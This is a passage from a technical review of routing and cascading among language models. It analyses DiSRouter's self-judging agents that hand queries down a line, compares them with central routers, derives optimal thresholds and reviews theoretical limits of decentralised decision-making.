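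Some commercial models may not need the training. Zheng and colleagues built a line from GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, with costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, using only a prompt that told the models to refuse when in doubt. The models were more accurate on the queries they accepted than on those they refused. At α = 0.5 the line scored 0.76 on two familiar mathematics datasets, below the 0.81 of GPT-4.1-nano alone. On harder mathematics from other sources it scored 0.41, just ahead of GraphRouter's 0.38, with 61% accuracy at a cost of 0.41. But always using GPT-4.1-mini on these harder problems gave the same accuracy at a cost of 0.4.

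### Does the accounting favour the line?

DiSRouter's cost figures count only the model that answers. If all five models ran in full, a query that reached the end of the line would cost 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.3 instead of 0.9. Whether the omission matters depends on how much a refusal costs.

Zheng and colleagues found that the 7B model took 3.9 seconds on average to write an answer and 0.08 seconds to refuse. A query that went all the way to the 14B model spent 0.24 seconds on four refusals and 5.4 seconds on the answer, so the refusals added 4.5% to the answering time. If each refusal costs the same fraction of a model's price as it takes of that model's answering time, the full path costs about 0.94. At α = 0.5, this lowers the utility of the longest path by 0.02 and that of the average query by less than 0.01. The lead over GraphRouter was 0.08, so it would remain after counting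 the refusals.

DiSRouter's delay is also small. A user waited 0.08 seconds on average before its answer began, compared with 0.02 seconds for GraphRouter, 2.6 for FrugalGPT and 3.5 for AutoMix.

These timings come from models on the researchers' own hardware. A commercial provider also charges for reading the query, and every agent on the path has to read it. Suppose the provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Reading a query with a 1,000-token passage would cost $0.002, and writing a 200-token answer would cost another $0.002. A refusal would then cost about half as much as an answer, and the path through all five agents would cost 1.6. Refusals could also become expensive in models that reason at length before they reply. DiSRouter's agents avoid this because they refuse before they start reasoning.

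The treatment of AutoMix looks harsher. AutoMix has a small model answer and then check its own answer, and uses the result to decide whether to call a larger model. Zheng and colleagues had the model check each answer ten times and set the cost of checking equal to the cost of answering. At α = 0.2, AutoMix's average cost was 1.10, higher than that of the most expensive model in the pool.

The smallest model's checks in AutoMix seem to have carried no information. A cost of 1.10 is exactly what results if the 0.5B model answers and checks every query (0.1 + 0.1) and the 14B model then answers it again (0.9). On the same assumption, the cost of 0.58 at α = 0.5 means that 42% of queries went to the 14B model. Picking that 42% at random would have given an accuracy of 58%, the same as AutoMix achieved. The cost of checking doesn't explain the poor result, because removing it would have raised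 the utility at α = 0.5 only from 0.29 to 0.34, still well below every system except RouteLLM. AutoMix might have done much better with a more capable first model.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show that sampling answers to decide when to escalate can cost more than it saves. They measured how far ten sampled answers from a 1B model disagreed in meaning, and used this to decide when to call a 12B model. On school mathematics, the pair at its best setting got 52.8% of problems right, against 48.4% for the large model alone, but the ten samples made the pair 39% more expensive than calling the large model every time. With five samples, the pair could match or beat the large model's accuracy at a lower cost. DiSRouter's short refusals give it an advantage over any method that has to sample full answers first.

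### Did training make the agents better at the tasks?

DiSRouter trains the models that answer, while the central routers in the comparison leave them unchanged. If the training also improved the models' answers, some of DiSRouter's lead would come from that improvement rather than from routing.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether training had made the agents more capable by sampling ten answers to each query and counting the query as solvable if at least one was correct. Training changed the share of solvable queries by less than one percentage point, so they conclude that the agents hadn't become more capable.

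This check can miss cases where training makes a model answer correctly more often. If a model solves a query in three attempts out of ten before training and eight out of ten afterwards, the query counts as solvable both times. Reinforcement learning could plausibly have this effect, since it rewards correct answers and the agents practised on the same seven datasets that supplied the test questions. A cleaner comparison would let GraphRouter route among the trained agents, with refusals turned off. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.05 to 0.08 lead comes from better decisions about which model should answer.

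### Is a model the best judge of itself?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the lead to the models' ability to recognize which queries they can answer correctly. To test this, they compared three predictors of whether the 7B model would answer a query correctly. One was the trained 7B model itself, whose answer or refusal counted as its prediction. The other two were external classifiers, built on Llama-3-8B and on RoBERTa, a BERT-family model with 0.13 billion parameters. The test set had 5,000 queries that the 7B model could solve and 5,000 that it couldn't.

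The model judged itself correctly 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the Llama classifier and 56% for the BERT-type one. Zheng and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of solvable queries that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Readers can use accuracy and F1 together to work out roughly what kind of mistakes each judge made.

| Judge | Accuracy | Solvable queries accepted | Unsolvable queries accepted |
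|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 80% | about 85% | about 25% |
| Llama-3-8B classifier | 71% | about 97% | about 55% |
| BERT-type classifier | 56% | about 75% | about 63% |

The Llama classifier's main fault was that it predicted yes too often. Training data in which the 7B model is usually right can easily produce this bias, and a stricter threshold might correct some of it. The even split of the test set also makes the bias look worse. If the 7B model could solve 81% of the queries, its average on the familiar datasets, the same error rates would make the Llama classifier right about 87% of the time and the 7B model about 83%. The queries that reach the 7B model in the cascade are harder than average, because three smaller models have already passed them on, so the true share it can solve lies somewhere between 50% and 81%.

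The judges differed in training as well as point of view. The 7B model learned from repeated attempts at each query in both stages, while the classifiers learned from one right-or-wrong label per query. The Llama classifier also started from a different model, which may have had less knowledge of the subjects.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. Two large models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were trained in the same way to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Neither model predicted its own success better than the other did. The tie is weaker evidence than it appears, because Llama answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same.

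They also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the past answers of eight models, including its own, and compared it with a copy trained only on its own past answers. Both then judged whether Qwen3-8B's answers to new questions were correct. The version trained on all eight models' answers was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the other. Both could read the answer they were judging, which DiSRouter's agents can't do when they decide to refuse, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that having a record of past successes and failures matters more than being the model that is judged, and a central component can pool the records of every agent.

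This reading fits DiSRouter's figures. The untrained Qwen models had whatever inside information a model has about itself, but their refusals were nearly random. After training on a record of which queries they had solved, they became good at judging whether they could answer a query.

DiSRouter's test also lacks a comparison with simple measures of question difficulty. Without one, a judge can score well just by detecting that a question is obviously hard. Pishehvar and colleagues found that their disagreement signal predicted a small model's mistakes on artificial arithmetic problems no better than a rule based on the number of digits and operations, but on school mathematics it was far better than a count of the steps in the solution. For DiSRouter, the BERT-type classifier is a rough substitute for this comparison, since it should have been able to recognise the dataset and obvious signs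 of difficulty. It did little better than chance, so the 7B model's 80% probably reflects more than recognising those features.

### The case that central routers only lack data

In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation for why central routers do badly. They think a router fails because it lacks information about how the models have performed, and that it can get this information without any model judging itself.

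For evidence, they collected the results of eight models on about 10,000 coding tasks of nine kinds, such as fixing bugs, designing algorithms and writing tests. Then they asked one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as a central router for 2,919 of the tasks, and varied only what they told it.

| Information given to the router | Average score |
|---|---|
| The task and short descriptions of the models | 41.41 |
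| The same, plus the kind of task | 41.18 |
| The task and each model's past scores by kind of task | 47.74 |
| No router: a fixed rule picks the past best model for each kind | 47.50 |
| Oracle | 57.00 |

Adding the past scores raised the result by 6.3 points, or 15.3%, and closed about 40% of the gap to the oracle. It also raised spending by about a third. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is missing information rather than poor reasoning.

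The first half of that conclusion is sound, but their other results weaken the second. They gave all eight models the router's job with no past scores, and the results ranged from 39.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 46.87 for Qwen3.5-Plus. That 7.6-point range, among models given identical information, is wider than the gain from the past scores. The ablation used Sonnet, the second-worst router of the eight, so it had unusual room for improvement. Without the scores, Qwen3.5-Plus came within a point of what Sonnet achieved with them.

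Large central routers didn't do much better than small ones either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned routers with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and all of them scored between 46.2 and 46.8. DiSRouter's baselines could be criticized for using central components of half a billion parameters or fewer, since Li and colleagues gave several central routers a 7-billion-parameter encoder. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that bigger baselines might not have changed the ranking much, but DiSRouter's own test of judges suggests otherwise, since the 8B classifier clearly beat the BERT-type one.

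To supply the missing information, Zhou and colleagues built a central router called ACRouter. For each new task, it looks up the ten most similar past tasks, picks a model, runs the resulting code in an isolated environment, and stores the outcome. ACRouter scored 49.98, compared with 43.83 for always using Claude Opus 4.6, at well under half the cost.

They also tested the routers on 176 long programming tasks that require work across many files, which the routers hadn't trained on. Four simple learned routers solved between 9% and 21%, fewer than choosing a model at random (31%). ACRouter solved 62.5%. But GPT-5.4, one of the eight models ACRouter could choose from, solved 75% on its own in a later run and cost $41, compared with $53 for ACRouter. As with DiSRouter, always using one well-chosen model was harder to beat than most other routers.

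Zhou and colleagues say that a router should rely on the results of running code rather than on a model's assessment of itself. This principle guides their design, but they didn't test it against any self-judging system. Running the code is obviously a better check where it is possible, but it isn't possible for most of the questions DiSRouter handled, and it can happen only after a model has written the code.

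The two sets of findings mostly don't conflict. DiSRouter's training also supplies performance data, since each agent learns which queries it has solved and stores this in its own weights instead of in a central table. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because GraphRouter and the external classifiers also learned from past results and still lost. Recording results by kind of task can also only help so much. Zhou and colleagues calculate that knowing the kind of task removes only about 27% of the uncertainty about which model is best for it. The rest depends on the particular task, and an agent's judgement of a single query could supply some of that information.

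They disagree about whether the models themselves or a central router should judge which model answers a query. Zheng and colleagues hold that only the model itself can judge this well, but neither their experiment nor the coding study shows it. Settling the question would require comparing the self-judging models with a central router of the same size as the agents, trained on the same repeated attempts and routing among the same models.

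## How can agents coordinate without exchanging messages?

The agents in DiSRouter pass queries down a line but exchange no information about themselves, such as how confident one agent was or how capable the later ones are. They still work as one system because their designers fixed several things in advance.

The order of the agents is fixed, so no agent has to choose where to send a query. The last agent must answer, so an earlier agent can refuse without checking that another will accept. Every agent's prompt contains the same instruction about how much accuracy matters relative to cost, so an operator can make all the agents more or less willing to answer by changing one setting. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 65% of queries under the strictest instruction and 77% under the loosest. The agents were also trained with the same reward formula, so they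 share a standard for when an answer is good enough.

A refusal gives later agents some information, because the queries that reach them tend to be hard. DiSRouter's training does not use this information, as each agent was trained on a random sample of all queries rather than on those that earlier agents would have passed to it.

### Can models find a convention themselves?

Without a fixed order, agents might still coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Game theorists call such a choice a *focal point*. Two people who each name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if their numbers match, would win 1% of the time if they chose at random. They do much better in practice, because many people pick 1, 50 or 100.

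*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. Its main comparison used 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models roughly matched the people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap.

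Models from the same family agreed more often than models from different families. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which was a poor way to match other players because the experimenters presented each question's options in three random orders. A simple convention for networks would therefore be to show every agent the same options in the same order. A designer who can do that can usually also set the order of the agents, which is more reliable than counting on models from several companies to pick the same option on their own.

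### DiSRouter's threshold

In the second stage of DiSRouter's training, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward for a refusal is (1 − α)^γ. The exponent γ, which Zheng and colleagues call the reliability factor, lies between 0 and 1. If an agent has a probability p of being right, answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average. The agent therefore earns more by answering when

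p > (1 − α)^γ.

Zheng and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes the threshold in the second training stage the square root of 1 − α. Their reason is that people usually want high reliability and accept a steep fall in accuracy only when saving money matters most. The first stage used a threshold of 1 − α, so the second is stricter at every setting.

| Preference factor | Cut-off in the first stage | Threshold in the second stage |
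|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.447 |

The reward encourages these thresholds, but the agents don't follow them exactly. At α = 0.5, the second stage raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.707, which should have produced more refusals and a higher average cost. Instead the cost fell from 0.52 to 0.32. The agents had probably learned to refuse too often in the first stage, when half of their examples were refusals.

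The line is modular because the threshold formula does not include the agent's own cost or anything about the agents after it. A 0.5B model with four larger models after it therefore has the same threshold as a 7B model with only one.

### The best rule for a whole line

The best rule comes from working backwards from the end of the line, as Shaikh did with the tokens of a single answer. Let pᵢ be agent i's chance of answering a query correctly and cᵢ its cost, and suppose that refusals are free. Let Vᵢ be the highest expected utility the line can get from agent i onwards. The last agent, K, must answer, so

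V_K = p_K − αc_K.

Every earlier agent can either answer or pass the query to the rest of the line, so

Vᵢ = max(pᵢ − αcᵢ, Vᵢ₊₁).

Agent i should therefore answer when

pᵢ ≥ αcᵢ + Vᵢ₊₁.

With two agents, this is the rule p ≥ q − α(c₂ − c₁) from earlier. With more, Vᵢ₊₁ covers all the agents downstream, not just the next one. Suppose α = 0.5 and the 3B Qwen model has a 30% chance of answering a query correctly, the 7B model 35% and the 14B model 90%. The 3B model's answer is worth 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and the 7B model's is worth 0.35 − 0.35 = 0, so comparing only these two values would make the 3B model answer. But the 14B model's answer is worth 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, so both smaller models should hand the query on.

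In practice, Vᵢ₊₁ has to be an average over many queries. It can be higher than the value of always using any one later agent, because each later agent also decides whether to answer. Suppose the 7B model can solve half of the queries that reach it and can identify which ones, and the 14B model solves 80% of either half. Always using the 7B model is worth 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, and always using the 14B model is worth 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. If the 7B model answers only the queries it can solve and hands on the rest, the pair is worth 0.65 on the first half and 0.35 on the second, an average of 0.50. The 3B model's threshold is then 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. It would be only 0.55 if calculated as though every query the 3B model handed on went to the 14B model.

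The table applies the rule to DiSRouter's pool at α = 0.5, under the simplifying assumption that each later agent has its average accuracy on every query.

| Agent | Cost | Average accuracy | Value of always answering | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.1 | 38.0% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1.5B | 0.2 | 59.0% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 3B | 0.4 | 73.1% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 7B | 0.7 | 80.9% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
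| 14B | 0.9 | 85.5% | 0.40 | must answer |

DiSRouter's shared threshold of 0.707 lies within this range, which may help explain why it works as well as it does. But the best threshold rises along the line, because a small agent saves a lot of money by answering, while the 7B model saves little. The true thresholds for the later agents are probably lower than these, since the queries that reach them are harder than average and the 14B model is less likely to solve them.

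### What a common threshold loses

Three examples at α = 0.5 show how much utility the common threshold can lose on a single query.

| Chances of being right | With the 0.707 threshold | Utility | Best decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: 0.60, 14B: 0.65 | 7B hands on | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 | 7B answers | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| 0.5B: 0.72, 1.5B: 0.95 | 0.5B answers | 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 | 0.5B hands on | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
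| No agent can solve it | Everyone hands on | 0 − 0.45 = −0.45 | 0.5B answers | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |

In the top row, the 7B model refuses to answer because its chance of being right is below 0.707, although the only agent left is barely better and costs more. In the middle row, the 0.5B model's chance of being right is high enough to pass the threshold, but a slightly more expensive model would almost certainly be right.

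The largest loss comes from queries that no agent can solve, which travel the whole line because each agent correctly rates them as beyond its ability. They made up about 7% of the queries in DiSRouter's main test. If all of them reached the 14B model, stopping them at the start would raise average utility by 0.07 × 0.40, or about 0.03. That is an upper limit, because the 0.5B model can't easily distinguish queries that no model can solve from those that a larger model could. A real system would also do better to tell the user that it has no answer than to return the smallest model's guess, but the utility formula scores the two alike, and DiSRouter's last agent isn't allowed to refuse.

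Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out when fixed thresholds are optimal in a cascade whose models write an answer before the system decides whether to continue. Apart from minor technical assumptions, three conditions must hold: the estimated costs are the same for every query, the estimated quality of the models that haven't run yet is also the same for every query, and the expected quality of running the cascade up to a given model equals the quality of that model alone, so that earlier answers add nothing. Even then, the thresholds may differ between models, whereas DiSRouter uses the same threshold for every agent.

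Dekoninck and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with a rule that weighs all the later models, scoring each method by its average performance over a range of budgets. On RouterBench, with artificial noise added to the estimates, the rule gained at most about two points over fixed thresholds. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, it raised the score from 38.5 to 53.2 with ten models and from 45.9 to 50.9 with five. The fixed threshold did badly there because the check was a set of tests that each attempt either passed or failed. Any threshold above zero therefore sent the problem to another model after every failed attempt, which is expensive when no model can solve it.

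On SWE-Bench, the system checked each attempt with the benchmark's own tests, so its check was perfect. A better rule is of little use if the agents' estimates of quality are too noisy. When Dekoninck and colleagues estimated quality from token probabilities instead of tests, the better rule gained less than one point in three of four comparisons and 8.5 points in the other.

### Accuracy per unit of cost

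Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, approaches the same problem by asking which thresholds give the highest accuracy for a given budget per query. The *frontier* is the curve of the highest accuracy available at each budget.

With two models, the cheap one always answers and reports a confidence score, and the system calls the expensive one if the score is below a threshold. At the best threshold,

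accuracy of the expensive model − accuracy of the cheap model = λ × cost of the expensive model,

where both accuracies are for queries whose score is exactly at the threshold. The number λ is the accuracy gained per extra unit of spending, and economists would call it a shadow price. If λ is 0.5 and the expensive model costs 0.9, a call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 45 percentage points.

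The slope of the frontier is the difference in accuracy between the expensive and cheap models, divided by the expensive model's cost. If that difference shrinks as the cheap model's confidence rises, each extra dollar buys less accuracy than the last. Bouchard found this pattern over 90% to 100% of the range of scores in the five pairs examined. On the mathematics and programming sets, the expensive model was no better than the cheap one, or was worse, over the 16% to 19% of the range where the cheap model was most confident.

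In a longer cascade, each threshold has to satisfy a similar condition:

expected gain in accuracy from handing on ÷ expected extra cost of handing on = λ.

The gain and the cost both include everything that happens in the rest of the line, including the chance that a later agent hands the query on again. It matters that λ is the same at every stage. Suppose that handing on the queries at an early agent's threshold gains 0.10 in accuracy for 0.2 of extra cost, while handing on those at a later agent's threshold gains 0.10 for 0.5. The early agent gains 0.5 of accuracy per unit of cost and the later one only 0.2, so the operator could get more accuracy for the same money by making the early agent hand on more queries and the later one fewer.

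This supports DiSRouter's convention of giving all the agents the same weight on cost, because they then trade accuracy against cost at the same rate. But an agent also needs to estimate the accuracy and cost of the agents after it in the line, and DiSRouter's reward includes neither.

### Do more agents help?

Bouchard tested these ideas with eight models from five providers on five benchmarks. One method picked the best pair of models for each budget, another chained together every model worth its cost, and a third picked the best sequence of any length. Bouchard also tested a simple central router that chose a model based on the query's wording. The table shows how much each method saved, compared with always using the most accurate model, while keeping 90% of that model's accuracy. The figures come from the version of the paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

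| Benchmark | Best pair | Full chain | Best sequence | Central router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.7% | 59.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74.5% | 67.2% | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.5% | 66.7% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 15.1% | 1.3% | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.1% | 41.4% | 51.2% | 64.9% |

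The full chain saved less than the best pair on every benchmark, and allowing longer sequences never improved on the pair. The programming figures may be out of date, because a later version of the paper lists a top model that is more accurate and about a quarter of the price.

The full chain did badly mainly because every model on a query's path writes a complete answer, and each answer is billed. The central router had an advantage because it could avoid this expense by sending a hard query straight to a large model. DiSRouter's short refusals also avoid most of it, so Bouchard's results don't show that a long line of self-judging agents would do worse than a pair.

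But the results also show that optional extra models added almost nothing, and this may well apply to DiSRouter, whose line did about as well with three agents as with five. The later version of Bouchard's paper contains a formula that helps explain it. Compare an agent that hands on its least confident queries with one that hands on the same number at random. Averaged over all possible numbers of queries handed on, the gain in accuracy is

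r × [π(1 − π)(A − ½) − π′(1 − π′)(A′ − ½)].

Here r is the share of queries that reach the agent, and π is the share of those it gets right. A is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. The symbols π′ and A′ are the same quantities for the rest of the line, but A′ still uses the first agent's score, so it measures how well that score predicts whether the later agents will succeed.

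Suppose every query reaches an agent that is right half the time, with A = 0.8. The first term is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the rest of the line is right 80% of the time and A′ is 0.7, the second term is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the gain is 4.3 percentage points. If only 40% of queries reach the agent, the gain falls to 1.7 points.

A score can predict an agent's own success very well and still be a poor guide to when to hand on a query, if it mainly reflects how hard the query is for every agent. A good score has to separate the queries that only this agent would get right from those that only the later agents would. Agents trained solely on their own successes and failures, as DiSRouter's are, have no direct way to learn to tell these two groups apart.

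### What a little communication buys

In a line of agents, each agent could supply the missing information by sending the agent before it one number, an estimate of Vᵢ, or perhaps one for each type of query. If the 14B model sent a value of 0.20 for a certain type, the 7B model's threshold would fall from 0.707 to 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, and it would answer the query in the top row of the table of losses. If the 1.5B model sent 0.85, the 0.5B model's threshold would rise to 0.90, and it would hand on the query in the middle row. Zheng and colleagues suggest sharing information about later models in this way, so that a very hard query could go directly to the last one, but they haven't tested it. Sharing these estimates would make the system somewhat less modular, because replacing one agent would change the numbers that all the earlier agents rely on.

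One number per agent can also be enough when the agents have no fixed order. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies a 1979 result by the economist Martin Weitzman. Each model is a closed box with an unknown reward and a known cost of opening. If the answer already in hand is worth exactly the box's *reservation price*, opening the box brings no net gain on average. For a model that costs c and is right with probability p, this price is 1 − αc/p. At α = 0.5, the reservation price is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80 for a 1.5B model with a 50% chance of being right, and 1 − 0.35/0.80 = 0.56 for a 7B model with an 80% chance. The best policy tries models from the highest price to the lowest and stops once the best answer so far is worth more than the next price. It would therefore try the 1.5B model first, even though that model is less likely to be right.

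The rule requires a way to judge an answer's quality after paying for it, and it assumes that models fail independently of one another, which language models often don't. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) extends the approach to a system that must learn the prices as queries arrive. Agents can also share how busy they are, as in *DEALS* (2026), where queue lengths influence which neighbour receives a task.

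*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a richer kind of message in a system called Inter-Cascade. An ordinary cascade discards the strong model's work after each answer, so the weak model hands on the next similar query too. In Inter-Cascade, the strong model also writes a *strategy*, which contains the query, its answer and general advice for solving similar problems. When a new query arrives, the system adds the strategies from the two most similar past queries to the weak model's prompt. The weak model then answers, and the system calls the strong model only if the weak model's confidence is too low.

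The weak model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the strong one was Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old by now. The table compares Inter-Cascade with a similar cascade that doesn't share strategies.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the cascade | Queries sent to the strong model | Accuracy of the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% → 70.4% | 59.4% → 30.8% | 15.0% → 48.1% |
| GSM-Plus | 52.8% → 58.3% | 46.3% → 32.4% | 22.5% → 38.7% |
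| MetaMath | 65.2% → 71.6% | 49.3% → 23.7% | 35.0% → 58.2% |
| NASA-History | 71.9% → 72.6% | 26.7% → 22.5% | 66.2% → 66.7% |

The three sets with large gains consist of mathematics problems and include many variations on the same questions, which is the ideal case for reusing advice. On NASA-History, which has no such variations, the strategies improved accuracy by less than one point and cut calls to the strong model by about a sixth. A network that receives varied queries would probably get results closer to those on NASA-History.

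The advice itself was essential. When Wu and colleagues gave the weak model similar past questions and answers without any advice, its accuracy on GSM-Symbolic fell to 10%, and the cascade sent 65% of queries to the strong model. Strategies from randomly chosen past queries helped the weak model only slightly, raising its accuracy to 17%.

Wu and colleagues report cost savings of 16% to 52%, but these figures seem to leave out the weak model's extra cost. They closely match the fall in the strong model's tokens, while the longer prompts more than doubled the weak model's tokens. The omission could matter a great deal if the two models' prices are close.

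Inter-Cascade's strategies make the weak agent more likely to answer correctly, but they don't help it judge whether the strong agent would succeed where it fails, which is the problem in the table of losses. A strategy also reveals more than a single number would, because it includes an earlier query and its answer. If different organisations own the agents, one user's question could end up in another company's prompts.

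## Could a central controller always do at least as well?

DiSRouter's self-judging agents beat the central routers they were tested against, but a better central controller might have matched them. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that no network of agents can make better decisions, on average, than an ideal controller that sees everything the agents see.

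### The theorem

Ao and colleagues model the network as a finite directed acyclic graph, a set of agents joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The right answer, Y, is unknown. All the agents may see a shared signal, B, such as the user's query, and each may also receive a private signal, Z, such as the result of a database search. The agents send messages along the links, and the last one chooses an action, A. A loss function scores the action, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

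Let E stand for B and all the private signals together. A central Bayesian decision maker sees the whole of E, works out how probable each possible answer is, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If V(E) is its average loss, the theorem is

average loss of the network ≥ V(E).

Whatever messages the agents send, their final action depends only on E and on random choices that carry no information about the right answer. The central decision maker could therefore simulate the whole network and get the same average loss. Since it takes the best action available given E, it does at least as well as the network, whose agents can lose some of the information in E as they pass it along.

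For example, suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and three agents each read a different document. Each document points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. A controller that reads all three and follows the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

If the agents are in a line and each can send only a "yes" or a "no" to the next, their best scheme is for the second agent to send "yes" only if both documents so far point to yes. The third agent answers yes if it receives a "yes" or if its own document points that way. This is right 74.2% of the time. If the second agent could instead send the number of documents pointing to yes (0, 1 or 2), the line would match the controller at 78.4%. So a network can equal the controller, but only if its messages carry all the information relevant to the decision.

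The theorem also covers a mesh with loops if the number of hops is limited, because each visit to an agent can then count as a separate node in the graph.

Ao and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions to measure how much information real messages lose. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly when it read the questions itself. In relays, the first agent described the question and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, the last below the 25% expected from guessing. On a subset of 50 questions, three-agent relays scored 75.2% when agents sent a probability for each option and 58.1% when they sent prose.

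The falls in a self-routing network should be much smaller than these, because an agent that hands on a query normally sends the original text. It usually leaves out its own assessment, as in DiSRouter.

An agent can, however, improve the network's decisions by bringing in new evidence from a tool or database that no other agent has. On questions about 200 fictional entities, GPT-4.1-mini scored 24.3% alone and 82.7% when it could look the entities up. But the theorem's controller would have that evidence too.

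### What a real controller lacks

The ideal controller has unlimited computing power and gets all its information without using any resources, but a real one may be a small model that can't predict which queries a much larger agent can answer. The agent's assessment of its own ability would then give the controller new information, which is how Zheng and colleagues explain DiSRouter's advantage.

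Evidence that models have such private knowledge is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that when the judge could read the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama-3-70B's correctness better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out a possible flaw in such comparisons. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, an outside model can predict the other's failures from its own, which could hide any real self-knowledge. But in the paper's own tests, across five datasets and three models, the advantage of using a model's internal signals also effectively vanished against strong outside models. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, though this concerns predicting what a model will do rather than whether it will be right.

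Even if agents do know themselves best, they could report their confidence to a controller, so self-knowledge alone doesn't justify removing it.

A real controller may also be unable to use all the information it receives. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make nearly the same argument as Ao and colleagues, but add that language models use long or noisy inputs imperfectly. The guarantee assumes a controller that uses its whole input, so a network that filters the input well could do better than a controller that overlooks part of it.

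Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to reason with, on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, average accuracy across four models and two question sets was 39.0% for the single agent and 38.0% for the best kind of team, in which two agents debated. With 100 tokens, debate led 37.0% to 29.0%, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. *PACE* (2026) adds that teams can do better than a single agent when a task divides the information between agents from the start or lets them use outside tools in parallel.

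A central controller's errors also spread to the agents it directs. In an example from *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams, a central planner misjudged how far the task had progressed, which left every robot idle and delayed the search for a missing object. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the other agents generally can't compensate for a controller's poor choices, because they don't see the whole task.

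A central controller can also lose its advantage when decisions must be fast. *ROAR* (2026) tested teams in action games. One model controlling every player did better than separate models when the game waited for each move. When the game advanced every 40 milliseconds, the single model had little or no advantage and sometimes did worse. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the central controller's median response took 4.9 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for a model that controlled one player.

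The theorem also doesn't affect the earlier arguments about privacy, robustness to failures and ease of changing agents, and collecting every agent's information may not be worth the effort. The theorem does show that dividing a decision among agents cannot improve it by itself, so DiSRouter's lead must come from what its agents learned or from weaknesses in the routers it was compared with.

### How hard is it to find the best local rules?

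Even when a network could match a controller, someone has to find the rules that its agents should follow. The standard model of this problem is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it by seven components:

- the agents
- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to each agent
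- the probability that each combination of actions leads from one state to another
- the reward
- the observations each agent can receive
- the probability of each observation.

In a routing network, the state could include the query, which agents can solve it and how busy each agent is. An agent observes only the query, its own confidence and perhaps its own queue. It can answer the query or hand it to a neighbour, and the reward is the utility of the result.

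A *local policy* maps everything one agent has observed so far to an action. A *joint policy* contains one local policy for each agent. The planning problem is whether some joint policy can earn a given total reward within a given number of steps.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, though later work dates the result to 2002) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. With one agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If that agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial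 time.

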